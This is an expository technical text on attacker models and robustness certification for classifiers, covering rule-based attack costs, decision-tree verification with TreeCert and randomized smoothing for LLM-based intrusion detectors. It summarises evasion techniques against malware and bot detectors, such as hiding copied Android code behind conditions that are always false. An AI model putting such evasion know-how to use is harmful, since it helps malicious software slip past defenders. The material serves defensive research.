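Ranking changes by difficulty may be easier than giving each one a numerical cost. Chen and colleagues assign increases and decreases in each feature separately to one of four categories: negligible, low, medium or high cost. Each category limits the percentage change, with smaller limits for higher costs. For a phishing operation, for example, registering new domain names is low cost, while renting servers with new addresses is medium cost. An expert chooses the category by considering the money required, any loss of malicious function and the risk of arousing suspicion.

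Chen and colleagues' model gives each feature a separate range, so it cannot represent a shared budget, although they consider it as expressive as the rule-based model. In the (6, 8) example, the ranges would be 4 to 6 and 8 to 10. Together they allow (4, 10), which would cost 18 under the rules.

### Transformations of text, documents and programs

Rules can also apply to inputs that are not lists of numbers, such as text. In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) define a string transformation by a match condition, a rewrite and a maximum number of times it can be applied. The match condition, usually a regular expression, identifies the parts of the text the attacker may change. The rewrite gives the possible replacements for each part.

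One transformation deletes common words such as "are" and "at". If the attacker may use it once on "They are at school", the attack set contains the original, "They at school" and "They are school". If the attacker may use it twice, the set also contains "They school".

Another example lets the attacker apply each of two transformations at most once. One replaces "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", and the other swaps two adjacent vowels, as a typing error might. The attacker can produce six strings from "This house is nice", counting the original, because the second word can be "house" or "huose" and the last can be "nice", "enjoyable" or "pleasant".

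Zhang and colleagues let each character of the original take part in only one rewrite, so the attacker cannot go on to swap the vowels in "pleasant". Under the (R, K) model, by contrast, a rule can apply to the result of an earlier one. The budgets also differ. Zhang and colleagues cap each string transformation separately, so using one does not reduce how often the attacker can use another.

For documents and programs, the transformations usually insert, delete or replace parts. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack on detectors of malicious PDF files that adds and removes elements in the file's internal tree. The attackers then run the altered file in an isolated environment to check that its malicious network activity continues. An attack on Windows malware detectors only appends bytes to the end of the program, leaving the malicious code unchanged. Attackers who want to disguise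 who wrote a program can apply a fixed list of changes that preserve its behaviour, such as replacing a "for" loop with an equivalent "while" loop.

### Conditions on attacks against real objects

A list of transformations alone does not ensure that the transformed input is useful to an attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions for an attack in the problem space and designed an attack on Android malware detectors to meet them.

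- **Available transformations.** The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically. The Android attack only adds code, which it copies from harmless apps.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered object must still do what the attacker needs. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so the definition relies on a set of tests. The Android attack places the copied code behind a condition that is always false, so the code never runs.
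- **Plausibility.** The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it. The Android attack copies complete, working pieces of real apps, and it rejects any piece that would add more than one new permission.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The changes must survive any cleaning that the defender does before classification, such as removing code that never runs. The Android attack uses conditions whose value is hard to determine without running the program, so the cleaning software cannot tell that the code is dead.

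An earlier Android attack by Grosse and colleagues fails the last condition. It adds entries to the file that declares an app's permissions, and a defender can detect and remove permissions the app never uses. The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues evaded both a linear malware detector and a version of it hardened against evasion, with every app that their software could modify without crashing.

In certification, ignoring whether transformations preserve a program's semantics only adds broken programs to the attack set, which can cause false alarms. Leaving out a transformation that attackers can use is worse, because the certificate then doesn't cover attacks that use it.

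### Rules, constraints and costs

Rules, constraints and costs are easy to confuse in these models. A rule generates attacks by turning one input into others. A constraint filters out vectors that no real object could have. A cost ranks attacks by the effort they require, and a budget excludes those that require too much.

The difference between distance-based and rule-based attackers matters when features depend on each other, as in "total bytes = connections × bytes per connection". For example, a record with 10 connections and 500 bytes per connection must list 5,000 bytes in total. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) handles dependencies of this form in attacks on a network traffic classifier.

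The equation is a constraint that a vector can satisfy even if the attacker cannot produce it. The vector (22, 500, 5000) violates the equation, because 22 connections of 500 bytes make 11,000 bytes, and (22, 500, 11000) satisfies it. The vector (2, 500, 1000) also satisfies it, but an attacker who can only add connections could never produce that record.

A matching rule would be "open one more connection and send s bytes over it". It adds 1 to the number of connections and s to the total, then recalculates the average. Every record it produces satisfies the equation. Applying the rule twelve times with s = 500 gives (22, 500, 11000), but repeating it can never reduce the number of connections to 2.

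The equation and the rule do not determine which attack counts as smaller. Instead of opening twelve connections of 500 bytes, the attacker could open one of 7,000 bytes, which gives about (11, 1091, 12000). If each connection uses one unit of the budget, this attack uses 1 unit and the other uses 12. L2 distance on the raw numbers reverses the order, at about 7,025 for the single connection and 6,000 for the twelve.

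The (R, K) format cannot express the connection rule directly, because each of its rules changes only one feature. Separate rules for the three features could produce a valid record, but only by passing through invalid ones. An evaluator who uses the equation as a filter must therefore apply it only to the final vector. Applying it after every step would prevent the attacker from changing any of the three numbers, because changing one alone breaks the equation.

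Without the filter, the attack set is only an over-approximation. Leaving out the rule for total bytes is more serious, because the attack set would then contain no record with a different total, and a certificate would not cover any real attack that opens a new connection and sends data over it.

FENCE keeps related features consistent by updating them together. At each step, it selects the feature that most affects the classifier's score, changes it, and recalculates the features that depend on it. If the result is too far from the original, it halves the change and tries again. Chernikova and Oprea report that adding 12 connections could change a prediction from "malicious" to "benign".

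FENCE still limits the attack by distance, as do many attacks that their designers call constrained. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) look for the change δ with the smallest L2 norm that fools the classifier and satisfies g(x + δ) ≤ b, where each component of g expresses one constraint. The equation for bytes becomes two inequalities, one for each direction. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) offer a gradient-based attack that includes the constraints in its objective, and a search that optimizes for misclassification, a small change and valid features together. Both papers model a distance-based attacker with added constraints on the features.

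Such filters remove obviously invalid values. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an attack designed for images put values up to 247,739 in a field that records the state of a network connection as one of a few categories. A constrained version of the same attack produced only valid categories.

Filters are often incomplete. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, distinguishes constraints on which features can change, on each feature's type and range, and on relationships between features. Only 28 studies enforced constraints on relationships, fewer than enforced either of the other kinds, and 13 enforced all three. In 14 studies, researchers wrote the constraints by hand from domain knowledge.

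Software can also infer constraints from data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses an attack called CaFA, which searches the data for combinations of values that never occur together. A logic solver checks each altered record against these constraints, and the attack adjusts any record that violates them. Inferred constraints suit an attack because it needs only one plausible record. They are riskier for a certificate, since a combination missing from the data may be just rare, and an attacker may be able to produce it.

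The costs assigned to transformations need their own evidence. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) models attackers who have a financial budget and may gain more from some successful attacks than from others. A fraudster, for example, could reasonably spend more to get a large loan than a small one. In network security, *NOS-Gate* (2026) sets explicit operational budgets for an attacker who changes packet timing and, within limits, packet size.

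### Transformation graphs

Researchers assigned costs to evasion long before TREANT. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues looked for attacks with approximately the lowest cost against a simple probabilistic classifier. Lowd and Meek later defined the cost as a weighted sum of the absolute changes to the features. This weighted L1 distance allows different costs for different features, but increasing a feature costs the same as decreasing it by the same amount.

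*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) combines transformations and costs in a graph. Each node is an input that the attacker can create, and each directed edge is a transformation, weighted by its cost. The path cost from one input to another is the smallest total weight of any path from the first to the second. With a budget K, the attack set contains every node whose path cost from x is at most K. Directed edges make asymmetry simple to represent, because a change that the attacker cannot undo has no edge back.

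The lowest path cost to any misclassified node measures how robust a prediction is, since the graph contains no attack with a lower cost. A search can find this minimum by exploring nodes in order of their cost from x until one fools the classifier, but this is often slow. A* search saves work by adding to each node's cost a lower bound on the remaining cost. If each edge's cost is the distance between its two inputs, a distance-based certificate can provide that bound, because the attacker must travel at least the certified radius before the prediction changes. In a test on a Twitter bot detector, A* explored up to 32 times fewer nodes.

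Kulynych and colleagues also priced attacks on this detector in dollars. Online services at the time charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet. The attacker could buy more of these but could not remove any. Of the 41 accounts the detector had classified as bots, 70% could evade it, at a minimum cost that averaged $35.70 and ranged from $0.02 to $281.60. For the other 30%, no combination of purchases in the graph changed the prediction.

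## How distance balls and rule-based attack sets contain one another

Researchers call a guarantee "tight" in three different senses, and comparisons of attacker models easily mix them up:

- The assumed attack set matches what attackers can actually do. This is realism, and it depends on facts about attackers that no proof can supply.
- The analysis adds little error to the attack set it starts from, which is the sense used so far.
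- The certified set is large, so the certificate makes a strong claim.

Size gets most attention in work on randomized smoothing, where the certified set is usually a ball and a larger radius is better. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, add different amounts of noise to different features, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid. They call one certificate superior to another if its set strictly contains the other's, and they also compare volumes. A set can have the larger volume without containing the other. For example, an ellipse with half-widths 0.5 and 2 has an area of about 3.1, and a disc of radius 0.8 around the same input has an area of about 2.0, but neither contains the other. The largest disc inside the ellipse has a radius of only 0.5, so the ellipse is the weaker certificate by L2 radius.

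Volume also exaggerates differences when there are many features. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports a median certified volume on CIFAR-10 that is 706 orders of magnitude above an optimistic version of ANCER, although the radii of its certified balls are similar to those of standard smoothing. Because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, stretching a set by a factor of 1.7 in every direction would increase its volume by about as much. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) reports both a radius, which depends on the feature with the least noise, and a volume measure, which depends on the geometric mean of the noise over all features.

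A larger attack set can be less realistic because it can include changes that no attacker can make. Certifying against those changes doesn't benefit the defender, and it may cause certification to fail on inputs that could otherwise be certified.

### A certificate covers every subset

If a classifier is correct on every member of a set, it is also correct on every member of any subset. A certificate for a ball therefore covers a rule-based attacker whenever the ball contains every vector that attacker can reach. If the attacker can reach even one vector outside the ball, the certificate is not enough, because the classifier could be wrong on that vector.

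*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* points out that a defender who is unsure of the attacker's costs needs only a lower bound on them. Lower costs give a larger attack set, so by the same argument, a certificate computed with costs that are too low still holds when the true costs are higher.

The (6, 8) example shows how much larger a covering set can be than the true attack set. With a budget of 10, the attacker can apply one rule that lowers the first feature by up to 1 at cost 5 and another that raises the second by up to 1 at cost 4. By using each rule once, the attacker can reach any vector in the square between 5 and 6 on the first feature and between 8 and 9 on the second. Using the first rule twice adds the line segment from (5, 8) to (4, 8), and using the second rule twice adds the segment from (6, 9) to (6, 10). Segments have no area, so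 the attack set has the same area as the square, which is 1.

The farthest reachable vectors are at distance 2 in L1, L2 and L∞, so a ball in any of these norms needs a radius of 2 to contain every reachable vector. The table compares these balls with three smaller sets that also contain them all.

| Set | Area | A vector in the set that the attacker cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable set | 1 | none |
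| Smallest convex set that covers it | 2 | (4.5, 8.4), which would cost 14 |
| Triangle with proportional costs | 2.5 | (6, 10.4), which would cost 12 |
| Bounding box | 4 | (4, 10), which would cost 18 |
| L1 ball | 8 | (8, 8), impossible at any cost |
| L2 ball | 12.6 | (7.2, 9.2), impossible at any cost |
| L∞ ball | 16 | (8, 10), impossible at any cost |

The triangle with proportional costs comes from a relaxation in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. Under this relaxation, the cost of each change is proportional to its size, with separate rates for increases and decreases. Here, lowering the first feature by a and raising the second by b costs 5a + 4b. Costs under the rules come in whole steps, so the relaxed cost is never higher than the real one, and the triangle contains every attack the rules allow.

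Suppose a classifier is correct at (6, 8) and changes its label only when the first feature exceeds 7. The attacker cannot raise that feature, so the prediction is safe. But all three balls contain (7.5, 8), so no analysis can certify the prediction over any of them. The bounding box limits the first feature to values from 4 to 6, so an analysis could certify the prediction over the box.

Now suppose the label changes only in the corner where the first feature is below 4.5 and the second is above 9.5. Reaching that corner takes two uses of each rule and costs 18, so this prediction is also safe. The box and the L∞ ball both contain the corner, so checking either gives a false alarm. The corner is more than 3 away from (6, 8) in L1 and more than 2.1 away in L2, so the prediction can be certified with either the L1 or the L2 ball. This holds even though the L1 ball has twice the area of the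 box.

A classifier that changes its label in both regions cannot be certified over the box or any of the three balls. It can still be certified over the overlap of the box and the L1 ball, which contains the whole attack set because both the box and the ball do. This overlap is the convex set of area 2 in the table, and any method that works with a single convex set must cover at least that area.

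### How large the ball must be

Before using a ball certificate against a rule-based attacker, an evaluator must know that the ball contains every attack the rules allow. Calzavara and colleagues note that this is straightforward to check for distance-based attackers but computationally infeasible in general. A norm defines the attack set with a formula, while rules define it only through the sequences of rules an attacker can apply.

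For rules with fixed step sizes, though, a safe radius is easy to compute. Let s_j be the largest change that rule j permits and k_j its cost. Each unit of budget then buys a movement of at most the largest ratio s_j/k_j, and the triangle inequality bounds the total distance from x by

r = K · max_j (s_j / k_j).

In the example this gives 10 × max(1/5, 1/4) = 2.5. The true covering radius is 2, because the attacker can take only whole steps. The search method of Kulynych and colleagues relies on the special case in which every transformation costs exactly the distance it covers. The ratio is then 1, so no attack within budget K can end up outside the ball of radius K.

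The radius of a ball that contains the attack set can be useless when features have different units. Besides raising capital gains and working hours, the census attacker of Calzavara and colleagues can lower capital losses by $200 at cost 5 or raise age by 1 year at cost 10. With a budget of 80, the attacker can raise capital gains by $3,200. A ball in the raw units that contains this change also contains a 3,200-year increase in age.

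Rescaling the features removes this absurdity, but not all of the excess. A weighted L∞ ball could allow changes of up to $3,200 in gains and losses and up to 8 in hours and age. The attacker can move each of these four features in only one direction, so a box that respects direction has 1/16 of the ball's volume. The features also share a budget, so where no precondition interferes, the reachable set occupies at most 1/24 of that box, by the formula for the volume of a four-dimensional simplex, and at most 1/384 of the weighted ball. With ten such features, the fraction would be below one in three billion. Whether the excess matters depends on how the classifier behaves on the points the attacker cannot reach.

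Some transformations change an image so much that a ball large enough to include them is useless for certification. Cullen and colleagues observe that norm-based threat models are unlikely to cover rotations and translations of an image. For example, shifting a chessboard pattern of one-pixel squares sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the L∞ distance between the two images is 1, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image.

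### Writing a distance ball as rules

Calzavara and colleagues write in *TREANT* that their rules cover or approximate the standard distance-based models, giving L0 as an example. An attacker who can change up to k features to any values is represented by one rule per feature. Each rule has no precondition, permits any change and has a cost of 1, and the attacker's budget is k. Applying a rule twice produces no new inputs, so the attack set is exactly the L0 ball of radius k.

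For an L∞ ball of radius ε, the natural rule lets the attacker add any amount between −ε and ε to a feature at cost 1. The ball lets all d features change at once, so the budget must be d. But then the attacker can use the whole budget on a single feature and move it by up to dε. With two features and ε = 1, an attacker starting from (6, 8) can reach (8, 8), which lies outside the ball.

In this example the rules add only line segments to the ball, four in total, so the area stays at 4. A classifier that changes its label when the first feature exceeds 7.5 is safe throughout the L∞ ball but fails on some of the added vectors. A prediction can therefore be robust over one set but not over another of the same volume.

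No choice of costs lets a fixed list of single-feature rules with a shared budget describe an L∞ ball exactly at every input once two or more features can change. Let K be the budget and c(v) the lowest cost of raising the first feature from v to v + ε. The attacker must not be able to reach v + 2ε, so c(v) + c(v + ε) must exceed K, and at least one of these costs must exceed K/2. The same is true of the second feature. At an input where both features start from values whose cost exceeds K/2, raising both by ε exceeds the budget, although the L∞ ball allows it.

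The obstacle to expressing an L∞ ball exactly with rules is that a rule's precondition depends only on the current value, not on whether the attacker has already changed it. Calzavara and colleagues' method for certifying trees also accepts attackers written as arbitrary programs. Such a program can keep one flag per feature, change a feature only if its flag is unset, and then set the flag. Each feature can then move once, by at most ε, which gives the L∞ ball exactly.

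Rules that change features in small steps can approximate an L1 ball. Suppose each rule adds between −s and s to one feature at cost s. A budget equal to the ball's radius r is too small to cover the ball, because a partial step uses as much of the budget as a full one. With r = 2 and s = 0.1, changing two features by 1.95 and 0.05 stays within the ball but requires a budget of 2.1. An evaluator who set the budget to r could therefore certify a prediction as robust even though an attack within the ball changes it. A budget of r + ds, where d is the number of features, covers the whole ball. With two features, that budget is 2.2, and the attacker cannot reach anything beyond L1 distance 2.2.

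L2 is harder to approximate this way. If a feature's original value is 0, moving it to 1 adds 1 to the squared distance, but moving it from 1 to 2 adds 3. The cost of a step would have to depend on how far the feature has already moved from its original value, and a rule cannot express that. A program could store the original value and compute the distance directly.

### Path cost as a distance

Write c(x, z) for the path cost from x to z, or infinity if no sequence of rules turns x into z. The attack set for budget K is then

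A(x) = {z : c(x, z) ≤ K},

which is a ball of radius K around x, with path cost as the distance. A rule-based attacker is thus a distance-based attacker in a broader sense. The smallest path cost to a misclassified input plays the role of the largest safe radius.

Path cost satisfies the triangle inequality, c(x, w) ≤ c(x, z) + c(z, w), because an attacker can go from x to z and then from z to w. If the rules have positive costs, it is zero only when x = z. It lacks three other properties of the distance given by a norm:

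- It need not be symmetric. Going from (6, 8) to (5, 8) costs 5, while no sequence of rules leads back.
- It can depend on the starting point. Raising the second feature by 1 costs 4 from a value of 8, but is impossible from 11, where the precondition fails.
- It need not grow in proportion to the change, since a partial step costs as much as a full one.

Cullen and colleagues describe the size of a certified ball as a reliable proxy for the attacker's cost. That can be true only where cost grows with distance at a similar rate in every direction. At the prices Kulynych and colleagues used for Twitter bots, $10 buys 400 likes or five tweets. An L1 ball large enough to allow adding 400 likes also allows adding 400 tweets, which would cost $800, and removing 400 likes, which the attacker could not buy at all. The practical difference is that the distance-based model fixes a norm in advance,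 while the rule-based model builds its distance from the actions available to an attacker.

The price of changing one input directly into another may differ from the cost of the cheapest path between them. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* allows any cost function that is zero only when nothing changes, and notes that one direct change may cost a different amount from two smaller ones. Suppose a seller charges $20 for 1,000 followers and $5 for 500. With a budget of $10, an attack set based on direct prices excludes an account with 1,000 more followers, but an attacker can reach it by buying 500 twice. A certificate for the direct prices would not cover this attack. Defining the cost between two inputs as the total price of the cheapest path adds that account to the attack set.

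### Per-feature boxes

A simpler format gives each feature its own range. Vos (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Trees Against User-Specified Threat Models*, lets the user set separate limits on how far an attacker can lower and raise each feature, including zero and infinity. For a categorical feature, the user lists the permitted replacements. For example, an attacker could change their reported language from "English (UK)" to "English (US)" or "English (AU)". The attack set for numerical features is a box around the input, and equal limits in every direction give an L∞ ball.

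Boxes can represent asymmetric changes, fixed features and categories, which were the three reasons Calzavara and colleagues turned to rules, but they leave out the shared budget. Vos omitted it deliberately, arguing that it requires arbitrary costs for changing features, and represents stronger attackers with wider boxes. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* defends accumulated costs as realistic, because changing more features usually costs an attacker more. The better choice probably depends on the application. A budget suits someone buying followers with limited money, while a box may suit someone filling in a form, where one more lie takes almost no extra effort.

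The missing budget also undermines the claim by Chen and colleagues that their per-feature ranges are as expressive as rules. Their ranges are more flexible than fixed limits because they can depend on the feature's value and on whether the input is malicious. For example, a feature with value 0.7 might be allowed to move between 0.45 and 0.90. But at any given input, the attacker chooses each feature independently, so the attack set is still a box.

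One of Chen and colleagues' arguments for their claim fails for the same reason. They write that giving every feature the same range captures attackers bounded by L∞ or L1. This is correct for L∞ but not for L1. An L1 attacker with radius 2 can change either of two features by 2 but not both, while the box formed by the feature ranges allows both, for a total change of 4. Chen and colleagues also leave a total budget for each kind of cost to future work, which is hard to reconcile with equal expressiveness.

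Rules with a shared budget are not strictly more expressive than distance balls, because a fixed list of such rules cannot exactly describe an L∞ ball, which is a box. Each format can represent attack sets that the other can only over-approximate, and a program with flags and a budget can represent both. A certificate for the bounding box still protects against the budgeted attacker, but checking the whole box causes false alarms in corners that the attacker's budget rules out.

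### Converting between norms

The subset argument also converts certificates from one norm to another. For any change δ to d features,

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖_∞.

An L2 certificate of radius R therefore covers every L1 attack of size up to R, but L∞ attacks only up to size R/√d. This is because an L∞ attack of size ε can change all d features by ε, which gives it an L2 size of ε√d. No finite L2 ball covers an L0 attacker if the features are unbounded. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, changing k of them has an L2 size of at most √k.

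*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) shows how much this conversion matters in practice. The detectors are two eight-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to classify network flows described in text. Li adds smoothing noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes and TCP flags (control bits in a packet's header). The resulting certificate covers an L2 ball in those features, with all others fixed.

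Li's threat model gives the attacker an L∞ budget of 0.05 on normalised features. The main results use an L2 radius of 0.05, which covers every L∞ change only up to about 0.01. The next table gives the L2 radius needed to cover the full budget, and the share of test flows that each model classified correctly with a certificate.

| Dataset | Features the attacker sets | L2 radius needed | Certified at 0.05 (LLaMA3 / Qwen3) | Certified at the radius needed (LLaMA3 / Qwen3) |
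|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 0.187 | 76.2% / 67.5% | 69.4% / 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 0.250 | 81.7% / 100% | 65.0% / 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 | 0.260 | 75.6% / 69.0% | 65.5% / 64.9% |

The RT-IoT2022 figures come from models trained with twice as many noisy copies, because the standard training left almost nothing certified at 0.05. Li acknowledges the mismatch between the norms and reports both radii, but treating the results at 0.05 as protection against the stated attacker would still overstate certified accuracy by up to 17 percentage points.

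Covering the cube with a ball also means certifying many changes outside the threat model. With 14 features, the smallest L2 ball that covers the cube has nearly 3,900 times its volume. Larger budgets cannot be certified this way at the same noise level. Li's threat model includes an L∞ budget of 0.15, which requires an L2 radius of at least 0.56. With noise of 0.25 and 200 samples per flow, the certified radius cannot exceed about 0.46, even if all the samples agree.

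Restricting the noise to features the attacker controls makes the certificate more relevant, but does not reliably make it easier to obtain. Li took models trained with noise on every feature and certified them first with noise on only the controllable features, then with noise on random feature sets of the same size. Averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, certified accuracy was 70.0% for the controllable features and 72.0% for the random ones. The reason to choose the controllable features is therefore realism, since a certificate for random features would leave out many changes an attacker can make.

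Converting between norms cannot make the certified distance balls cover changes to TCP flags. Each flag is 0 or 1, so flipping one is a change of size 1, far outside the L∞ budget of 0.05 and every radius in the table. Li treats the certificates as conservative for flags because no attacker within these radii can flip one. But Li also lists flags among the features an attacker can directly control, so a real attacker could flip one and leave the certified set. A larger radius can sometimes cover flag changes. With four times the noise, Qwen3's median certified radius on HIKARI-2021 was 1.83, enough for two flipped flags (√2 ≈ 1.41). LLaMA3's on CIC-IDS-2018 was 0.96, not quite enough for one. A rule that flips a flag at a stated cost would include this attack directly, without also allowing every other change of the same size.

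## Certifying decision trees against rule-based attackers

Certifying a decision tree is harder against a rule-based attacker than against a distance-based one, because the rules give no formula for the set of vectors the attacker can produce. The evaluator must first work out that set, or find a larger one that is guaranteed to contain it.

### Covering every attack

Several verifiers for decision trees use abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for proving properties of programs. The analysis runs a program once on a simple description of many inputs, instead of on one input at a time. A coarse description records only the sign of each number. The sum of two positive numbers is positive, but the sum of a positive and a negative number could have any sign, so the analysis records its sign as "unknown". Intervals are more informative because they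 record the smallest and largest value of each variable. Polyhedra also record linear inequalities between variables, such as x + 2y ≤ 7, which can rule out x and y both being large.

The answer is sound only if the starting description covers every attack. Calzavara and colleagues give this condition for SILVA, the verifier for tree ensembles that Ranzato and Zanella published in 2020:

A(x) ⊆ γ(α({x})).

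Here α turns the input into an abstract description, and γ gives all the vectors that fit it. SILVA describes inputs by intervals. An L∞ ball is a box, so the condition holds and the description adds no extra vectors. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2022), in *Certifying Machine Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, attribute SILVA's freedom from false alarms to this exact match, and note that SILVA supports only L∞ attackers.

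With rules, a box that looks large enough may miss attacks, because applying one rule can make another applicable. The earlier attacker starts at (6, 8) with a budget of 10 and can raise the second feature by up to 1 at cost 4. Suppose a new rule also lets the attacker raise that feature by up to 5 at cost 2, but only if its value is between 9.5 and 10. An evaluator who checked each rule only against the original input would ignore the new rule, because it doesn't apply at 8. But the attacker can apply the first rule twice to reach 10, then use the remaining 2 units of budget on the new rule to reach 15.

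If the list of rules is short, an evaluator can trace the chains of rule applications by hand and draw a box that contains all the reachable vectors. But no algorithm can always determine the exact set of reachable vectors when the attacker is written as an arbitrary program.

### One attack for each piece

Decision trees allow an exact method, which Calzavara and colleagues used in *TREANT* to measure the true loss under attack. The thresholds in a tree or an ensemble divide the input space into boxes, and all vectors in a box get the same prediction. Whenever a rule applies, the algorithm takes the range of values the rule can produce, cuts it at the thresholds for the feature being changed, and keeps one value from each piece and the two ends of the range. It then applies every valid rule to each resulting vector, and continues until the budget runs out. Calzavara and colleagues call the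 generated vectors representative attacks.

In the running example, the first rule can lower the first feature from 6 to any value down to 5. The tree tests whether this feature is at most 5, which splits the range into two pieces, the value 5 alone and all the values above it. The second rule can raise the second feature from 8 to any value up to 9, and no threshold falls in that range. The algorithm finds the successful attack (5, 8) after applying the first rule once. It has to try every representative before it can certify a safe prediction.

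The algorithm also splits each range at the endpoints of the rules' preconditions. Otherwise it could miss attacks like the earlier one, where the attacker has to stop at 10 on the way to 11.

The number of sequences grows exponentially with the budget. If four rules cost 5 each and the budget is 40, the attacker can make eight changes, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences even with a single representative per change. With two representatives per change, there are 8⁸, or nearly 17 million. Many of these sequences end at the same vector. If every change takes the full step and no precondition interferes, there are only 495 distinct vectors. But each extra threshold adds intermediate values from which later changes can start, so the list is much longer for a tree with many thresholds.

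### The attacker and the tree as one program

Calzavara and colleagues built a tool called TreeCert to avoid listing attacks. It begins by translating the tree and the attacker into Java. Each internal node of the tree becomes an if-then-else statement, and each leaf returns its label. The attacker becomes a loop:

1. Choose a rule at random, or stop.
2. If the feature satisfies the rule's precondition and the remaining budget covers the cost, add a random amount from the permitted change and subtract the cost from the budget.
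3. Return to step 1.

TreeCert also adds a counter for each rule and increases it by one each time the loop applies that rule. The random choices represent what the attacker could choose to do, so a sound analysis must cover every possible outcome. The loop followed by the tree forms a single program whose possible outputs are exactly the labels the attacker can obtain.

TreeCert first analyses the loop, using polyhedra. It goes round the loop repeatedly, loosening its inequalities to cover what each round can produce, until another round adds nothing new. Let x₁ and x₂ be the original features, x₁′ and x₂′ the altered ones, and n₁ and n₂ the two counters. For the attacker in the example, the analysis arrives at these bounds:

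- x₁ − n₁ ≤ x₁′ ≤ x₁
- x₂ ≤ x₂′ ≤ x₂ + n₂
- n₁ ≥ 0 and n₂ ≥ 0
- 5n₁ + 4n₂ ≤ 10

The last inequality represents the shared budget. Intervals could record only that each counter is at most 2, which would let the attacker use each rule twice, at a total cost of 18.

Because the bounds hold for any original values of x₁ and x₂, TreeCert computes them once for each attacker and reuses them for the whole test set. For the input (6, 8), it adds the constraints x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 8 and then follows the tree. The root tests whether x₂′ is at most 10. The attacker would need at least three uses of the second rule to exceed 10, which would cost 12, so only the left branch is reachable. The next node tests whether x₁′ is at most 5. The attacker can satisfy this test with one use of the first rule, which costs 5, so a leaf labelled +1 is reachable. TreeCert correctly does not certify the prediction, because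 (5, 8) is a real attack.

The input (8, 8) has the same label, −1, but even two uses of the first rule lower its first feature only to 6. Every reachable leaf has the correct label, so TreeCert certifies the prediction.

A loop can also prevent the inequalities from settling. The analysis then uses widening, which makes the process end by discarding bounds that keep changing. Calzavara and colleagues warn that widening can remove the budget inequality. The certificates would still be valid, but there would probably be far fewer of them, because they would have to hold against an attacker who can use the rules without limit.

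### Fractional uses of a rule

The argument that x₂′ cannot exceed 10 requires n₂ to be a whole number. If the analysis treats the counters as real numbers, n₂ = 2.5 satisfies 4n₂ ≤ 10, and x₂′ can rise to 10.5. The result for (6, 8) stays the same because an attack exists even with whole-number counters, but (8, 8) would lose its certificate. With fractional counters, the bounds for (6, 8) describe the triangle with proportional costs from the earlier comparison of areas.

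TreeCert uses polyhedra from Apron, a library for program analysis. Apron lets programmers declare variables as integers, and Jeannet and Miné (2009), in *Apron*, note that tightening the constraints on such variables can make polyhedra more precise. But according to the manual page for the polyhedra, APRON's *NewPolka (‘pk.h’)*, the library computes with exact fractions and normalises integer constraints only as an option of a separate function. Calzavara and colleagues do not report declaring the counters as integers or using this option, though their account of the example assumes whole numbers.

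The option might not help anyway. Normalising an integer constraint usually means dividing it by its coefficients' common factor and rounding the limit down. The coefficients in 5n₁ + 4n₂ ≤ 10 have no common factor, so this step alone would still allow 2.5 uses of the second rule.

Fractional counters can only enlarge the set under analysis, so they can cause false alarms but never invalid certificates. They had limited scope to cause false alarms in the experiments because every budget was a multiple of every cost. The maximum number of times an attacker could apply any single rule was therefore a whole number, although combinations of rules could still produce fractions. In the wine data, for example, an attacker with a budget of 20 who makes three changes at cost 5 has 5 units left. That is enough for two changes at cost 2, but an analysis with fractions would allow 2.5.

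### Precision and running time

Calzavara and colleagues tested TreeCert on trees with up to 1,024 leaves, using the census and wine data and a set of house sales from King County, Washington. The house tree predicts whether a property costs at least the median price. Its attacker has four rules, each at cost 5:

- Raise the living space by 50 square feet, if it is at most 3,000.
- Raise the land area by 50 square feet, if it is at most 2,000.
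- Raise the average living space of the 15 nearest houses by 50 square feet, if it is at most 2,000.
- Move the construction year forward by 10, if it is between 1900 and 1970.

The wine attacker can lower residual sugar by 0.01 at a cost of 2. It can also raise alcohol by 0.01, lower volatile acidity by 0.01 or lower free sulphur dioxide by 0.1, at a cost of 5 each. Each rule also has a precondition.

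The table gives the results for the smallest and largest budgets. The false positive rate is the share of truly safe predictions that TreeCert failed to certify.

| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary error | True loss under attack | Certified error | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 20 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Census | 80 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| House | 10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
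| House | 40 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Wine | 20 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Wine | 60 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

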